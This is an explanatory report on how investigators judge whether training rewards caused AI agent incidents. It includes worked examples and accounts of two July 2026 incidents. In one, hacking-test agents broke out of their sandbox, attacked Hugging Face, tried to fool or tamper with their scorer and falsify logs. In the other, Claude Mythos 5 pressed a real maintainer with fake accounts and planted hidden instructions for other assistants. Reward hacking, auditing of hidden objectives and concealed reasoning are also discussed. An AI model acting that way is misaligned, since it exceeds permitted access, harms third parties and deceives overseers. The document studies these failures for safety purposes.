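vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 as part of a training course in AI safety. Olmo 3 suits the purpose because its developers have published copies of the model from before and after RL. The attempt used the same approach of teaching a model conflicting preferences and checking which it followed, but RL did not make Olmo 3 more of a reward-seeker.

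This counts against the idea that any amount of RL produces reward-seeking, but it does not refute the o3 result, because the two models differ in size, training tasks and amount of RL. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that failing to find the effect in a new model could just mean the setup was poor. A stronger test would be to first train a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader, then check that the method could detect that training's effect.

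Other research suggests that RL does change how Olmo models respond to being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of RL. The version with more RL said about twice as often that it might be in a test. Earlier training in which the model imitated written examples had also raised this rate substantially, so RL was not the only cause. A model that recognises a test has more opportunity to try to please whoever marks it, but it does not necessarily do so.

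### Which premises depend on the training setup

Training reinforces a risky action that increases reward. This is the most general of the four premises because it follows from how RL works. It holds even when the instructions forbid the action and most training tasks offer no reason to take it. A developer can reverse the effect with a penalty, but only if the penalty is large enough and applied reliably.

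Whether a risky action scores best depends on the reward and the task, and Pan and colleagues found several flawed rewards that did no harm. Whether the agent tries the action depends on its ability, how long it trains and what its environment allows. OpenAI's finding that misbehaviour rose as its own agents trained is consistent with this. A developer can rule out such an attempt by a weak agent in a restricted simulator, but much less confidently by a capable agent with network access.

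Whether trained habits carry over to new tasks depends most on the setup. They transfer readily to tasks that resemble the training tasks, and unevenly to others. The o3 experiment suggests that enough RL can also produce a broader tendency to do whatever seems likely to score well with the grader, which would affect behaviour even in situations unlike any training task. So far researchers have shown this tendency growing in only one ordinary training run, and the attempt to show it in Olmo 3 failed.

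## How to tell after an incident that the reward was a cause

Suppose a delivery vehicle has crashed on an icy morning, and its owner must decide whether to rewrite the reward function or replace the cameras. Blaming the reward means claiming that with a different reward, and everything else the same, the vehicle would have been less likely to set out. If r is the reward that trained the agent and r′ is an alternative, the claim is

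P(risky action | r, all else equal) > P(risky action | r′, all else equal)

The claim that the reward was a cause is about probabilities, so a single crash can neither prove nor refute it. The claim also depends on which alternative reward is used for comparison. A crash penalty of 10,000 might have kept the vehicle parked even if a penalty of 25 would have made no difference. The reward may also be only one of several causes, since a crash may need both a lenient reward and a faulty camera.

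An investigator can use four tests to check whether the reward helped cause the incident. The simplest is a calculation that needs little more than the reward function and a log, and the most demanding is to repeat the full training.

### Comparing the run with a safer version

The investigator takes the record of what the agent did and writes a second version, changing only what is needed to make the behaviour safe. For example, the vehicle stays in the depot, or a coding agent stops before opening a forbidden database and submits the work it has. The investigator then scores both versions with the original reward function, discounting and rules for ending an episode. If the risky version scores higher, the reward function encourages the risky behaviour.

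The scores need to be averages over everything that could have happened after the decision. A vehicle that crashed scored −20 and a parked one scores 0, so comparing only the actual outcomes would suggest that the reward did not encourage the trip, even though it favours setting out whenever the chance of arriving is above two-thirds. Comparing actual outcomes can also wrongly suggest that the reward encouraged a violation, because an undetected violation may score higher than complying even if the sanction makes violations score lower on average. When the only options are to go or to stay, comparing the averages is the indifference-point test applied to one incident.

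An investigator should compare what the agent did with an alternative that differs only slightly, because a larger difference alters other things that earn reward. For example, the investigator should compare a reckless overtaking manoeuvre with waiting behind the slow vehicle rather than with never leaving the depot.

This test shows whether the risky run or the safer version earns more reward, but not whether the agent learned this during training. Even if the safer version scores higher, the reward may have contributed to the incident, because a poorly trained agent can settle on risky behaviour that earns some reward but less than the safer alternative.

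### Ruling out rival causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, provide a checklist of possible causes, adapted from methods used in fields such as aviation. It has three groups:

- System factors are features of the agent itself, such as its training data, its learning method, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
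- Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

A badly specified reward is usually a system factor. But Ezell and colleagues note that it also encodes a goal set by the task, so the remedy may be to state the task more clearly instead of replacing the reward.

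In the icy-morning example, the investigator would ask whether the cameras detected the ice, whether the instructions mentioned it, and whether the planning model had learned risk-seeking behaviour from another model. Public information is often not detailed enough to answer such questions. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the malicious text, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway.

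An agent's chain of thought can help show whether the reward was a cause. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But the written reasoning does not always reflect what caused the action, and penalising a model for thoughts about cheating can teach it to hide them.

Investigators can also make mistakes by ruling out possible causes one at a time, because several causes may act together. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial, but that together they may have made the model too flattering. Testing each change separately could have led investigators to rule out all of them.

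### Whether the behaviour grew during training

If the developer saved copies of the agent during training, an investigator can put each one in the same situation and count how often it takes the risky action. A rise from 2% in early copies to 40% in later ones would suggest that training strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI looked for this kind of trend when it reviewed its past training runs after the Hugging Face incident.

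Training also makes agents more capable, so a copy from later in training may break into databases more often because it has learned how. To check this, the investigator can add a task on which breaking in is just as easy but earns no reward. If break-ins increase only where they are rewarded, the reward is a much more likely explanation.

The reward may still be a cause even if the behaviour does not become more common from one saved copy of the agent to the next. The agent may have learned the behaviour before the developer saved the first copy, or the reward may have preserved a bad habit that a better reward would have removed.

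### Changing one thing and running it again

The most direct test is to train the agent again with r′, keeping the starting model, tasks and amount of training the same. This is expensive, and because training is partly random, the investigator must train several new agents under each reward to separate the reward's effect from chance. Even a clear result does not prove that the old reward was badly designed, because a heavier crash penalty can also compensate for a vehicle's misjudgement of the ice.

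Replaying the incident with the same trained agent takes less compute than retraining it with a different reward. The investigator restores the situation the agent was in and changes one condition, such as an instruction or a permission. The UK AI Security Institute did this after its own incident in July 2026. A replay can show that the agent would have behaved better with a clearer rule or fewer privileges, but not what a different reward would have taught it, because the old reward has already shaped it. Telling the agent that a new grader punishes violations tests whether it is reward-seeking, which is a separate question from whether the reward caused the incident.

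With either method, the number of runs needed depends on how often the agent takes the risky action. If it does so in 20% of runs and a change halves that rate, detecting the difference reliably takes about 200 runs of each version. If the action occurs once in a thousand runs, the investigator needs about 3,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### A pit that pays

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives a small example in which the same dangerous behaviour has two explanations. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and earns 10 for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two squares contain pits, which end the episode and normally score −10. The agent loses 0.1 for every other step, and the discount factor is 0.95. It learns by trial and error, choosing a random move 30% of the time to explore.

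The nearest pit is four steps from the start. If falling in earns R, the return from going there is

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × R = 0.857R − 0.285

The same calculation gives 6.38 for the goal. The two values are equal when R is 7.774, so the pit is the better destination only if its reward is higher than that.

| Reward for the pit | Return from going to the pit | Return from going to the goal | Best policy | What trained agents did |
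|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | goal | went to the goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | goal | went to the pit |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | pit | went to the pit |

Jueng trained ten agents with a reward of +5 for reaching the pit and ten with a reward of +20, and all twenty learned to go to the pit. At +20, going to the pit was the best policy. At +5, the agents would have earned more at the goal, but the pit was closer and ended the episode, so they never learned the goal's value. Jueng at first mistook the +5 result for reward hacking, and recommends calculating the best policy before diagnosing the behaviour.

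Comparing the run's score with that of a safer version distinguishes the two cases. Walking to the goal scores 2.38 more than entering the pit when the pit's reward is +5, but 10.48 less when it is +20. Retraining does not distinguish them, because agents learn to reach the goal in both cases once the pit's reward is back at −10. The reward is therefore a cause both times, in the sense defined at the start of this section. Better exploration should be enough to fix the behaviour at +5, but at +20 better training only makes the agent find the pit more reliably.

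Looking for growth during training could mislead an investigator here. At +5, every training episode ended in a pit, so the count would be flat throughout.

The discount factor also affects which destination the reward favours. Without discounting, the pit would be the better destination only if its reward were above 9.6. If its reward were 9, an investigator who forgot the discount factor would wrongly conclude that the agent had more to gain from the goal.

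A computer can find the exact best policy for a grid this small, but nobody can calculate it for an agent working on a large codebase. An investigator can only compare the risky run with the safer versions they think of. Finding one that scores higher proves that the risky run was not the best available, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it was.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

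An outside investigator may have recordings of an agent but no access to its reward function. The investigator can try to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a large set of rewards can explain the same optimal policy, even when that policy is known exactly. A reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, because every action is then equally good. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged.

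In the grid, the best route from the start leads to the goal whether the reward for entering the pit is −10, 0 or +7. Someone watching an agent follow that route could not tell whether the designer had penalised the pit heavily or nearly made it the better choice. This difference could matter a great deal if someone later moved the goal farther away.

Ng and Russell proposed ways to choose among the candidate rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that one of these ways favours rewards that are zero in most situations. This produces a simple reward, but the designer may have used a complicated one.

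Inverse reinforcement learning also usually assumes that the agent behaves optimally, or nearly so. An investigator who assumed this about the agents trained with a pit reward of +5 would conclude that the reward was at least 7.774.

Testing the agent in new situations, as well as replaying the original incident, can narrow down which rewards could explain its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) covers agents that choose better actions more often but with some randomness. It shows that an observer can recover such an agent's reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. But the result assumes that the agent is optimising the reward in a known way, which an investigator of a language model can't take for granted.

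### How well auditors find a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to audit the model without telling them the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

An automated investigator did much worse on the same model. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave it tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and examining the model's internal workings. It found the objective in 13% of runs and often fixated on its early hypotheses. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

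Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and further trained not to confess it. One behaviour was to write fixed answers to the test cases of an impossible programming problem and present them as a full solution. The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied openings for the target model to continue.

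The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The investigator sometimes had useful evidence and still missed the right answer. For the model that wrote fixed test answers, one tool picked up internal signals about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions.

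A stronger investigator might do better, but behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually in ordinary training. Even a correct guess would not have shown that a reward was responsible, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours with example conversations and invented documents, not with RL.

### Records and reporting rules

The developer holds most of the evidence for the four tests. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three kinds of record. Activity logs cover all inputs and outputs of the model and its connecting code, including the model's chain of thought. System documentation covers training methods, data and changes between versions. Tool records show what each tool allowed, what the agent tried to do with it, and the tool's state before and after.

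Their list leaves out the reward function's code and saved copies of the agent from different stages of training, which are both essential for judging a reward. The table adds both to their recommendations.

| Test | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Safer version | Reward code, discount factor, rules for ending an episode, log of the run |
| Rival causes | Instructions, tool outputs, permissions, chain of thought, change log |
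| Growth during training | Saved copies of the agent, training tasks, reward earned at each stage |
| Retraining or replay | Starting model, training data, exact version, random seeds, connecting code, state of the tools |

Some of these records may be deleted before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that a developer can extend after an incident, with longer storage where agents handle money or other sensitive matters. Since logs often contain private information, they propose redacting the logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller access.

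Public incident databases cannot supply the missing information, because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice committed signatories to report the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it, and to analyse the root cause. That analysis could cover a faulty reward, but Ezell and colleagues noted that, as of 2025, the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to use. The rules now in force may require more.

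### The 2010 flash crash

Two older investigations show how the tests work on real incidents, although neither involved a learned reward. On 6 May 2010, major US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the staff report from the two US market regulators.

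At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The group used a program whose target was to make its sales equal 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A person chose this target and the program did not learn, so there is no training record that could show the behaviour growing. But the target worked like a reward that omits a harm, because it defined success without counting the effect on prices.

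A slightly safer version of the program would have paused whenever the price fell too far. Each pause would have taken sales below 9% of volume, so this version would have done worse by its only measure. The target also made the program sell faster as trading volume rose. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be 4,500, and if volume doubled, the target would be 9,000. During the crash, high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume without bringing in many real buyers. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

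Other causes are much harder to rule out. Offers to buy E-Mini contracts had already fallen by 55% since the morning. Waddell & Reed, the firm widely blamed for the trade, argued that markets normally absorb trades of this size easily and that prices had risen while it was selling, in a statement quoted by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the US securities industry group SIFMA, also lists illegal manipulation among the main causes.

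The timing gives Waddell & Reed's argument some support. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net sales by investors of its type. The exchange then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The program kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold roughly its last 40,000 contracts while prices were rising. Its selling could not have caused the crash if the market had not been fragile.

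Nobody can rerun a market with one program changed, but the 6 May sale can be compared with one at least as large that the same fund group made within the previous year. In the earlier sale, the group combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the same number took 20 minutes. This is good evidence that the choice of program made the selling faster. It is weaker evidence about what caused the crash, because human judgement and market conditions also differed between the two sales.

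### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the car's software did.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

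Engineers chose the delay and the braking limits by hand, not by training on a reward. These settings balanced needless braking against slower reactions to real dangers, much as penalties in a reward function would. To judge whether Uber's priorities favoured the delay over braking at once, an investigator would need to know how often alarms were false and how much weight the company gave to avoiding a needless emergency stop.

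Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. By the time the software recognised the emergency, avoiding the collision required harder braking than its limits allowed. A separate rule prevented it from braking hard just to reduce the force of a crash. Without the delay, the car would only have sounded its alarm and begun to slow gently a second earlier.

The NTSB ruled out several other explanations, including operator fatigue, lack of driving experience and a mechanical fault, but could not rule out the operator's inattention. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a video. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors.

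Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated the crash with the factory system active and 20 variations in how the woman moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is strong evidence that switching off the factory system mattered, although the simulation assumed that the system's sensors worked perfectly.

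Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. But Uber had changed how the software tracked objects, predicted pedestrians' paths and braked in emergencies, so the simulation could not isolate the effect of any one change. With more than four seconds to brake, the car probably never needed its emergency rules. The result supports the changes to tracking and prediction, but provides little evidence about the delay.

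Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. However, it had also cut its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so this does not show that the car could have done without the delay at the speed it was travelling in Tempe.

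## Two incidents of July 2026 and what investigators found

The mutual fund's selling program and Uber's test car followed settings that people had chosen by hand. The agents in two incidents of July 2026 were language models trained partly through RL, so investigators could ask what that training had rewarded. Both times, the agents were taking a test of hacking skill and attacked people or companies that had no part in it. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, searched its own training records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing a model that Anthropic had trained. AISI could replay its incident under different conditions but could not examine the model's training.

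### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

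All the agents could install software packages through the same internal service. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving one another messages there on 8 July, then exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials they found exposed online, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on the company's production servers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and made the incident public two days later.

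Warning signs had appeared in the two months before the attack. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. It tried to get out through the package service and failed. Other agents succeeded on 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. Agents then overloaded the service on 4 July. After discovering that they had gained administrator control of it, OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the attack began.

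### What OpenAI found in its training records

OpenAI was testing the agents in July, not training them, so no reward during the attack could have taught them to carry it out. If a reward helped cause the attack, it did so through earlier training. OpenAI therefore reviewed chains of thought, actions and final answers from millions of past attempts, including attempts from the models' training runs.

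One case was the agent that took over its machine to change a timestamp. Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. It found a weakness that exposed the hidden copy, submitted that code unchanged and earned a positive reward. A safer run, in which the agent reconstructed the library honestly, could at best have scored the same as the exact copy, and any mistake would have lowered its score.

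OpenAI also found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise. Agents also probed computer systems outside the bounds of the task, a more worrying behaviour that increased over part of one run.

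Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about equally common through the run that OpenAI examined, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A count of all unauthorised messages would not have shown this increase. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training with an official tool for working with other agents, where cooperation helps, and that training then reinforced it. If so, agents learned part of the forbidden behaviour from rewards for a permitted one, and an investigator looking only for errors in the reward function could have missed this.

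The closest link between training and the attack is the package service. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using that service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and in July the model's agents again used it for both purposes. The setting had hardly changed, so there is less of the usual uncertainty about whether trained habits carry over.

The upward trends are correlational, and probing could also have increased because the agents became better hackers. A comparison with tasks where probing earned nothing would help separate the two explanations. The review relied heavily on chains of thought, so the counts might rise if later copies of the model simply wrote out their plans more fully.

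### The tasks that no model had solved

In many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, since a flaw in a program does not always give an attacker a way in. A task that no model has solved may also be very hard rather than impossible. In either case, an agent that has run out of legitimate ideas has more reason to look for illegitimate ones.

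Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI set different limits on how much the agents could reason, some far above what its customers can use. This makes the comparison closer to an experiment than the training trends are, provided that easy and hard tasks were spread evenly across the limits. It does not show whether the extra time made agents more willing to break the rules or only gave them more chances to find the board.

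### What METR and Redwood Research found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a separate account of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' full chains of thought. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. METR states that it noted in the report every removal that mattered to the conclusions.

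OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and 700 of those joined the attack. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting these flags because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. METR understands that OpenAI had never built this check, so the flags would have passed.

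Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. METR's account fits the timing better, because the agents could generate the flags before the attack began. It also supports Gans and Holden's reading, which assumes that disqualification was the worst penalty the agents expected.

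If METR is right, the agents were behaving much like reward-seekers. They had what the task asked for but lacked a way to make a grader accept it. But some agents also ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gather information for the others. Some of them already expected disqualification, so they had little to lose. The experiments could not raise their own scores, though, so a wish to score well on their own task cannot fully explain what they did.

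METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task, so confusion about the rules does not explain their behaviour either.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records. OpenAI found little sign that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers in addition to the automated graders. Falsification matters to any investigation that relies on transcripts to establish why the agents acted.

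METR could not check OpenAI's findings about training. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Because they analysed only agents that had used the message board, they could not compare those agents with the many that never joined.

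### Reward and the other explanations

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also stresses that the agents ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. The table gives the evidence for these explanations and for reward as a possible cause.

| Evidence | Kind of evidence | Who could examine it |
|---|---|---|
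| Unintended methods earned reward in training | Individual cases | OpenAI |
| Cheating and probing rose during training | Correlation | OpenAI |
| Unsolved tasks dominated the message board | Correlation | OpenAI, with partial support from METR |
| Agents with more reasoning joined more often | Correlation, with limits set by OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Agents wanted to fool the scorer | Agents' messages and reasoning | OpenAI and METR |
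| Product instructions and tools reduced attacks | Experiment | OpenAI |

Impossible tasks and reward can both be part of the explanation, because an outcome-only reward gives an agent the least reason to stop when a task has no legitimate solution. But an impossible task does not by itself make an agent attack another company. An agent could report that it had found no solution and fail the test harmlessly, so something else had made these agents keep trying.

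OpenAI calls this "persistence" and regards it as valuable. Outcome-only rewards plausibly encourage it, since an agent that keeps trying will finish more tasks than one that gives up. No published experiment on these models isolates that effect, so persistence may come partly from reward and partly from other training.

Messages from other agents are the strongest rival explanation for the scale of the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and, during its active periods, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. On their own, many of the 700 attackers might never have thought of attacking Hugging Face. But messages cannot explain how the behaviour began, because an agent had tried to break out through the package service in May, before the message board existed.

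In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also tested the effect of the missing safeguards by running ExploitGym with the standing instructions and supporting software from its coding product. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could then fall to less than a hundredth of its previous level. This is evidence that an agent's instructions and surroundings strongly affect its behaviour. It does not show where the tendency came from, since better instructions can suppress a habit that training has created, as they did in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*.

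Reward was probably one of the causes. OpenAI has documented cases in which the behaviour earned reward and became more common during training, and the agents repeated it using the same service. Nobody knows how much difference a better reward would have made. Finding out would require training a comparable model with a different reward, and only OpenAI has the starting model and the training tasks. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

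### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

AISI's incident began with a similar test, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and that the model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

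In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

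Broken tasks contributed here too. According to the trade publication Cyber Daily, AISI said it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had also assumed that it did not need to tell the models to avoid manipulating people. But impossible tasks cannot explain every case. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some cases an agent went straight to the harmful method even though it had instructions for the intended one.

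### What the replays changed

For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run in a simulator with no internet access. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced words such as "persona", which wrongly suggested that real people were part of the exercise, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

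The researchers ran 25 replays for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16. In each replay, the model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Outside the replays, the researchers also asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every replay. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

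Correcting the model's mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated changed what the model said but not its behaviour, so the belief does not explain the attack very well. An explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, but three attacks in 25 is still a high rate after such a plain instruction.

Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) also frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

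Järviniemi and colleagues then examined how the models justified their belief that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the exercise had to have a solution and every other way in was blocked, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. A model that reasons this way would treat a broken task as evidence that the attack is allowed.

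All the invalid arguments favoured continuing. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability probably does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues regard this pattern as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task, though they acknowledge that such motives are hard to establish.

### The same behaviour in other scenarios

To check whether the incident was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated hacking tests. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and gave the model a chance to attack someone outside the test. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that outside target, and the main reason found in its chain of thought when it did not complete the attack.

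| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
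| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models' reasons for attacking or stopping matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go further. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it thought no real people were involved.

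### Whether training rewarded the behaviour

AISI does not trace the attack to a training reward. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supports it. This is close to Baum's argument about undetected violations. But they present it as a hypothesis and call their evidence indirect, because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. Their replays could not show how training affected the behaviour, because they all used the already trained model.

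*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this incident, and separate ones in Anthropic's own tests, to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a September analysis of its own incidents, Anthropic said it had searched its training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. The reward may still have contributed, because several features of training may have acted together, as OpenAI suspected when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

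Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time, and suspects that changes to its RL and alignment training caused the decrease. If so, the later models would be the nearest thing to a retraining test, showing that different training produces different behaviour. But developers change many things between models, and Anthropic's newer models also considered that they might be in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs on the 100 scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or had realised that they were being tested. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

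## Changing rewards and penalties

A developer who decides that a reward helped cause an incident can change it in several ways, each of which corrects a different fault. The reward may not account for how the agent reaches its goal, or may penalise harm too lightly. It may give so much credit for progress that the agent never finishes, or omit a situation the designer did not foresee. Two changes described in earlier sections, credit for stopping and partial credit for "I don't know", correct rewards that give an agent nothing for declining a task.

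### Penalising harmful steps

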